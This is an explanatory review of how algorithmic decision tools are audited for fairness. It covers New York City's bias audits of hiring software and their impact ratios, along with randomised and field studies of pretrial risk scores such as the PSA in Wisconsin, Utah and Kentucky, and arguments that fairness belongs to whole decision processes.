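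Some audits have had more data. *Applied and Filtered* used five years of real decisions by an employment agency to follow differences between groups through each stage of recruitment. Outside auditors have also examined the Dutch checks on grants for students living away from home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit that used a bias-detection tool, and cites a follow-up study that Algorithm Audit carried out with the national statistics office, CBS. That study reached parliament in 2024.

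## Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's rules set the main measure for these audits, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

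The ratio comes from federal guidance on job discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, also called the 80 percent rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can lead to an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

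### Computing the ratio

The city sets out the calculation in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, with worked examples. In one, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84, which is above four-fifths.

The auditor repeats this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, and reports how many people it left out because their group was unknown. If the tool gives scores instead of verdicts, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The only ratio below 0.8 in this example is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 in the data, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out the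 ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action because of the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants, compared with Hispanic applicants. An employer could publish those figures, keep using the tool, and still comply fully with Local Law 144.

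### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

The low number does not show how many employers are breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit.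 Outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance" in an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise.

Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had reported that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. Both can be true because a full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a small group is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

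Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the missing applicants belonged to the same group. The city's first example leaves out 250 people. If all of them were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84 if the tool had rejected them all, and 1.27 if it had selected them all. Under the extreme assumption that all missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% would be. The city forbids auditors to estimate applicants' race or sex, even to calculate averages.

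The median is also a doubtful cut-off, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the rates are 3% for women and 7% for men and the ratio is 0.43, but the published audit would still show no gap.

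Some audits provide little information about real applicants. Auditors may use test data when they have too few real records, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Gerchick and colleagues also found different employers posting what seemed to be the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue. These shared results may be legitimate, since the rules allow a vendor to pool data from several employers, but a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

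### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the first two years of Local Law 144 enforcement ineffective. DCWP had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

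DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look for violations on its own initiative or to find out why so few people complain. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, though Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The annual audit is still required, but stricter enforcement would mostly produce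 more audits of the same kind.

### One ratio for many jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what pooling hides. It covers 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored by one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Based on the results, a model either recommends them for the job or does not, and the same model may serve several jobs. Employers are unlikely to consider anyone the model does not recommend.

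Every racial group passed the four-fifths rule when all the positions were pooled, as the vendor's researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after allowing for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
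| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Further applications recommended if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains how pooling selection rates across jobs can hide disparities. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. If it recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups. Under federal guidelines, each job is assessed separately, but the city's guidance lets auditors combine employers and types of job.

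Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact when it builds each model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. Models that showed parity in development evidently did not always maintain it with real applicants, as Amsterdam also found.

A fair tool would also select the groups at different rates if they differed in how well they suit particular jobs, but this defence depends on the games measuring suitability. Bommasani and colleagues had no data to test whether they do, and they point out that an American investigation can begin without such data.

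### Whether the tool predicts anything

A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample. The employer in the earlier example, who knew exactly which applicants were qualified and hired 36% of the men and 4% of the women, would have a ratio of 0.11. The useless lottery thus scores better than the perfectly accurate employer. The accurate employer's hiring may still be a concern, since past discrimination explained why so few of the women were qualified. But a selection-rate audit cannot show whether a low ratio comes from that history or from bias in the tool.

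In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that vendors benefit from advertising that their products have passed bias audits, although as far as he knows no vendor has let outsiders test whether its scores predict job performance. He cites a study of vendors' claims and practices by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020) as evidence that passing an audit has become a selling point that reassures clients. The same study supports his view that employers buy the tools partly to save money and partly as a legal defence.

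Few independent tests of hiring tools exist, and Narayanan finds their results discouraging. A tool called Retorio scored the same video interview performance much higher when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Pymetrics trains each model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees from random people in its database, so its scores measure resemblance to the current staff. Impact ratios don't show whether that resemblance is a valid proxy for doing the job well, which is a question of construct validity.

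Under American law, whether a hiring tool predicts job performance usually comes up only after someone has found adverse impact. The inquiry then turns to whether the employer has a business need for the tool and whether a less discriminatory one would meet that need. A tool that predicts nothing useful but has good impact ratios may never face this inquiry. An employer could check whether a tool works by comparing scores with the later performance of the people it hired, though it would not learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

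### People the ratio does not count

The ratio counts only people who applied. DCWP's guidance exempts software that searches banks of CVs, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. Suppose such software shows a vacancy to 1,000 men and 200 women, and a tenth of each group apply. If the employer's screening tool then selects half the applicants from each group, the ratio is 1, although the tool has selected 50 men and 10 women. The ratio also leaves out people who saw that a computer would assess them and did not apply.

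Local Law 144 does not require bias audits to cover age or disability. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. An audit under the law could be relevant only to his claim about race.

Ratios can also be equal when the same people are rejected repeatedly, since this could happen at the same rate in every racial group. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% all ten times, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, and the others used models built from the same games. Pymetrics kept the game results for 330 days. In a simulation, applicants needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been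 independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes how much this matters, arguing that passing the screening does an applicant little good unless it leads to a job. That seems right for a single application. It is less convincing when the same vendor's tool rejects someone at every employer, because long unemployment does its own damage and applicants can't be hired if no recruiter reads their applications.

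Narayanan thinks some hiring tools demean people by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine, such as by popping virtual balloons or answering recorded questions with no interviewer present. Employers use these tests mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely on the engineers and psychologists who design them. The burden therefore falls on people with low incomes, which comparing groups within a single system would not show.

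### Language models that read CVs

Employers who screen CVs with a language model can change the ratio of selection rates without changing the model, because they write its instructions and choose the cut-off. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100 and always gives a CV one point less under a Black-sounding name than under a white-sounding one. The difference in average scores looks trivial, but its effect on the ratio depends on the cut-off. If 40 of 100 CVs reach a cut-off of 80 under white-sounding names, and 15 of those score exactly 80, only 25 reach it under Black-sounding names, and the ratio is 0.63. If 60 CVs reach a cut-off of 70 under white-sounding names, and only 3 of those score exactly 70, the ratio is 0.95.

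An auditor can easily run this kind of test by submitting the same CV under different names, as researchers have long done with human employers. But names aren't the only sign of a person's group. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that AI systems make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, and a test that only swaps names would miss that. Glazko and colleagues studied disability bias in CV screening with GPT models, a bias that an audit limited to New York's required categories would not detect. The instructions can also change between annual audits. Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to compare one year's results with the next because the audits often didn't give the tool's version number.

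### Which laws prescribe a metric

New York City's rule is unusual in requiring a particular calculation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as a stand-in for protected groups. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices instead of audits, though courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk by default but has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

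The ratio's legal force therefore depends mainly on American disparate-impact law, which is unsettled. A 2025 executive order put the doctrine under scrutiny, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argues that enforcing it contradicts the main federal statute on job discrimination. New York State, by contrast, has amended its Human Rights Law to explicitly prohibit practices that look neutral but have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent, according to Paul Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that the amendment makes it riskier to keep using a tool after an audit has shown a disparity. The amendment also gives employers another reason to decide that their tool does not need an audit.

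### The case for these audits

Auditors can calculate selection rates without outcome data, and everyone can apply the same formula, which makes results comparable between firms. An agency can check whether a company has published its results without settling what fairness is. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of these audits only because the law had made them public. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities by calculating, for each job, the same ratio that had made the vendor look fair.

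Narayanan also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with correcting some cases of discrimination. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool after concerns about discrimination against people from poorer neighbourhoods. None of these changes came from a compulsory audit like New York's, so they are better evidence for looking for disparities than for this particular law.

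Several of the faults are easy to fix. The city could require a separate ratio for each position, calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and could keep all the audits in one public place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Testing whether a tool predicts performance would be harder, and employers would have to record how well the people they hire perform.

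## Field studies of officials who use risk scores

Judges and caseworkers usually decide whether to follow a risk score, but the score's error rates describe what would happen if they always followed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of such scores in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A tool that predicts better than judges can still have little effect on their decisions, because they often override it.

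### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for lower-risk defendants. Narayanan quotes a study of the change by the economist Megan Stevenson, who found that white defendants gained more than Black defendants. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties became much more lenient, while judges in racially mixed urban counties changed less, and not because the score was more biased than the judges. Within each county, release increased by similar amounts for both races.

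Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges start releasing 10 more people in every hundred. An urban county has 500 of each, and its judges release 2 more in every hundred. Across both counties, the release rate rises by 7.1 points for white defendants and by 3.3 points for Black defendants. No one could have predicted this difference by auditing the score, because the formula was the same in both counties.

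*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also cites Stevenson's finding that, before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than defendants in cities and suburbs. Rural judges therefore had more room to become lenient, and the reform may have narrowed the gap between regions even as it widened the one between races.

Judges may also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores before the state added recommendations in 2011, so the recommendations should have changed nothing if they only helped judges predict. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores, and found that the recommendations did change bail decisions. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice takes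 less of the blame if that person is arrested again.

How unequal a policy's gains look depends partly on the measure used. Ouss and Stevenson (2025), in *The Importance of Base-Rates in Differential Impact*, warn that common ways of comparing a policy's effects on two groups often don't answer the question researchers care about. If a reform cuts detention from 40% to 30% in group A and from 20% to 12% in group B, the drop is larger for A in percentage points (10 against 8) but larger for B in proportion (40% against 25%).

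*What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that after a 2017 reform in Massachusetts required judges to consider what people could afford, the share of white people in pretrial detention fell by 40% and the share of Black people by 3.1%. Black people would have gained as much in percentage points only if their detention rate had started 13 times as high as white people's, so the choice between relative and percentage-point changes hardly affects the comparison. Shang also describes research on New York City, where the risk tool recommended release about equally often for each race, but this did not guarantee equal treatment in court because judges did not follow the tool consistently.

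### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants for a risk of violence. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise to return to court.

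*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout only for even-numbered cases. The early analysis covered 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study, and the researchers followed them for a year. The table shows the share who had to post cash bail, calculated from the paper's counts.

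| | People | Cash bail without PSA | Cash bail with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA made almost no difference overall. Using a statistical model, Imai and colleagues estimated that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women whatever their risk and stricter for riskier men, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. They found no clear effect on the gap between white and non-white men, and left women out of the racial comparison because there were too few.

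The apparent effect on women comes almost entirely from non-white women, 17 of whom had to post bail without the PSA and 6 with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reanalysed the trial data and found that the estimate for this group was especially sensitive to the experiment's design, while the estimate for white men was the most stable. The result for women is therefore little more than a reason to test for the effect again in a larger trial.

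The full trial ran until the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the results after two years of follow-up in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, and most of the others got low cash bail. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

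Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have deterred very few people. They estimate that about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post bail, and that the judge's choice would not have changed the outcome for the rest. If so, even a perfectly fair and accurate score could have done little good in Dane County.

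### The same score elsewhere

A larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties produced a different pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests there. Judges made the first decision from paper files alone, with no hearing and no lawyers, and were far harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. In the raw counts, judges released 18% of people without bail when they did not have the PSA and 24% when they did.

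In Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judges, recommending cash bail for about 36% of the control group when the judges required it of 25%. Compared with the judges, the same score therefore favoured release in Utah and bail in Wisconsin. A false positive rate for the PSA's recommendations would not show this direction, which depends on what local judges were already doing.

Judges also use scores selectively. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in which high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, if judges had strictly followed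 the scores, the chance of incarceration would have fallen, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences.

Those judges may have been lenient with young defendants because they thought a 19-year-old deserves less blame. Someone who checked their decisions against the score would count that leniency as a mistake, because young people reoffend more. The leniency could also affect racial gaps, since Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones.

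Narayanan cites a study by Angelova and colleagues in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used information that it lacked. An audit that averaged over all the judges would not show that some of them improved on the algorithm.

### Error rates for decisions that change the outcome

An ordinary false positive rate can mislead when the decision affects the outcome. Suppose a court has 200 defendants, 80 of whom would commit a new crime if released. It detains 100 people, including 50 of those 80, and nobody commits a crime in jail. The records then show 170 people with no new crime. The court detained 100 of them, so the false positive rate is 59%. But 50 of those 100 would have committed a crime if released. Of the 120 people who would not have, the court detained 50, or 42%.

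The 42% is a counterfactual false positive rate, because it compares decisions with what people would have done if released. It is closer to what a defendant could complain about, but nobody can observe what detained people would have done.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) get around part of this problem with the Dane County data. The trial assigned the PSA at random, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. If judges with the PSA release more of these people, they must be requiring bail from fewer of them. In the early counts, 494 of 943 people without the PSA (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of 948 with it (53.1%). Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points as a share of everyone in each group. The share released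 and then rearrested fell by about 1.1 points. Chance could easily explain both changes.

This method estimates how much a score changes an error rate, but not the error rate itself. An auditor can learn whether the PSA increased unnecessary bail more for one race than for another, but needs further assumptions to learn whether the two races faced equal false positive rates to begin with.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led the court to require unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, including from non-white arrestees. Judges deciding alone did better than the PSA for anyone who thinks requiring unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. Below that ratio, the data don't settle which did better. Someone who would let ten guilty people escape to spare one innocent person would be well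 above it. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also did worse than the judges, though this is poor evidence about today's much stronger models.

Principal fairness goes a step further and considers what each person would do under either decision. Imai and colleagues sort people into types:

| If released on a promise | If required to post bail | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No new crime | No new crime | Safe |
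| New crime | No new crime | Preventable |
| New crime | New crime | Risky |
| No new crime | New crime | Backlash |

A decision rule satisfies principal fairness if people of the same type have the same chance of bail in every group, or Pr(bail | type, A) = Pr(bail | type, B). Equalised odds groups preventable people, for whom bail does some good, with risky people, for whom it does none. For missed court dates in Dane County, the model estimated that 67% of people were safe, 20% were risky and 13% were preventable, meaning that some amount of bail would help.

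The main objection is that nobody can observe a person's type, since each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues had to assume that bail never causes the misconduct it is meant to prevent, which rules out the backlash type. They admit this assumption could fail if raising the money pushes someone into crime. They also had to assume that their data contained everything relevant that the judge knew, but lawyers sometimes gave the judge other information, such as details about a defendant's job or family. Their results changed little when they relaxed this second assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues later dropped the types and considered only what people would do if released, to avoid the extra assumptions.

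Principal fairness also has the problem of infra-marginality. Judges can't observe whether a person is safe, so they must rely on evidence such as the person's record. If safe people in group A have long records more often than safe people in group B, applying one cut-off to accurate risk estimates will require bail from a larger share of safe people in group A. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a version of this criterion also nearly always rules out the best policies. And a court that required bail from a quarter of the safe people in each group would satisfy principal fairness, though none of that bail does any good.

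*Triage Score* proposes using the types for a different purpose, to choose a decision rule. An ordinary risk score predicts what a person will do without intervention, so it gives a high-risk person the same number whether or not bail would stop them. Imai, Shin and colleagues propose that officials assign a value to each decision for each type, then choose the rule with the highest expected value. They do not build such a score for any court. The method resembles Kasy's welfare-based audit, and it also leaves open who chooses the values.

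These methods all need an outcome that shows whether a decision was a mistake. Admissions officers have no such outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment in selective college admissions and instead measures how sensitive officers' decisions are to an algorithm's output.

### Where the cut-off belongs

People who compare error rates between groups usually don't question the cut-off. Stevenson and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson tried to find out where it should be by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a certain crime and spending a certain time in jail. Narayanan reports that the answers implied that even short stays in jail do grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

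Detention harms everyone detained, including those who would have offended. If a jail stay does harm L and the crime it might prevent does harm H, detention is worthwhile only when the probability p of that crime satisfies p × H > L, or p > L/H. For someone who considers a month in jail half as bad as an assault, the risk of an assault during that month must exceed 50%. For someone who considers them equally bad, no risk short of certainty is enough. In the early data from Dane County, 5.7% of people were arrested for a new violent crime within the year.

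Survey answers are an unreliable basis for an exact number. Most respondents have experienced neither jail nor assault and have to imagine them. The comparison also leaves out the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood and the effects of jail on detainees' families. Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results. But the implied cut-off is so high that modest corrections would not bring it near current practice.

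Evidence from actual releases supports the same conclusion for minor offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. Total hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. For every 1,000 arrestees, there were about 33 more missed court dates and perhaps 7 more rearrests. Someone who thinks the reduction in detention justifies these increases should want a higher cut-off for everyone in these cases, whatever the error rates by race. Equalising false positive rates at the old cut-off would only have redistributed the unnecessary detention between racial groups.

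### What benefit recipients want

Welfare decisions also raise the question of how much error to accept, and the people who bear the errors answer it differently from everyone else. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between a human caseworker with a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection.

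Many people would accept somewhat more errors from an AI for a quicker answer, but benefit recipients were much more reluctant. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at guessing how much non-recipients would trust it. In Britain, many respondents preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate.

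These were hypothetical choices, and distrust of a system does not prove that it is unfair. The surveys are more useful for deciding who should set the cut-off. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. If 70% of non-recipients approved of an AI system but only 30% of recipients did, 62% of the public would approve. A city that surveyed the general public would then find majority support for a system that most recipients reject.

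Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Appeals are still worth offering, because they correct errors whether or not anybody trusted the system beforehand.

### Fairness as a category error

Narayanan argues that findings like these show that much of the research on algorithmic fairness has asked about the wrong thing. He sees fairness as a property of the whole decision process, including the officials, the rules and the remedies, rather than of the scores alone. Asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is therefore "effectively a category error". He helped write the textbook that catalogues the metrics, and he describes that work as a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

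Narayanan's first test is to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's error rates. Courts would still be detaining people, based on a prediction, for crimes they had not committed. Many legal scholars object to that in principle because it treats defendants as hazards to contain instead of people responsible for what they do. He does not take a side in that dispute, but points out that equal error rates would not settle it.

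Error-rate and decision-rate metrics also don't measure whether people can appeal. Suppose two benefits agencies each wrongly accuse 10% of honest claimants in every group. At one, a claimant can show a caseworker the right payslip and clear up the mistake within a week. At the other, nobody answers letters and the debt goes to a collector. Every metric in this literature gives the two agencies the same result. Narayanan thinks the lack of explanations and appeals caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and that agencies resist these protections because they would have to pay for staff, an expense automation was supposed to save. He has also seen vendors sell tools as fully automatic, then point to fine print about human review once errors appear.

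He argues that some disputes are political and that no definition of fairness can resolve them. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. How far a retailer should make up for a history of segregation is a matter for public debate, and researchers can supply a metric to support almost any answer.

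Defenders of group comparisons can reply that they have exposed problems nobody had looked for, and Narayanan largely agrees. He writes that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, that the findings brought new attention to old inequalities, and that the pressure they created for accountability is a "notable achievement". He still regards equal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic, but never as a constraint to impose on a system. He complains that few cases ended with an adequate remedy. The hospital algorithm is a reasonable counterexample, since a better label removed most of its measured bias.

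The charge of a category error fits some uses of the metrics better than others. It applies to a vendor who uses them to certify a score as fair, but error rates can also describe people's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how much the PSA changed judges' own errors, and so studied the human part of the system, as Narayanan wants researchers to do. Stevenson found the Kentucky gap by comparing releases by race, but she had to look county by county to learn its cause.
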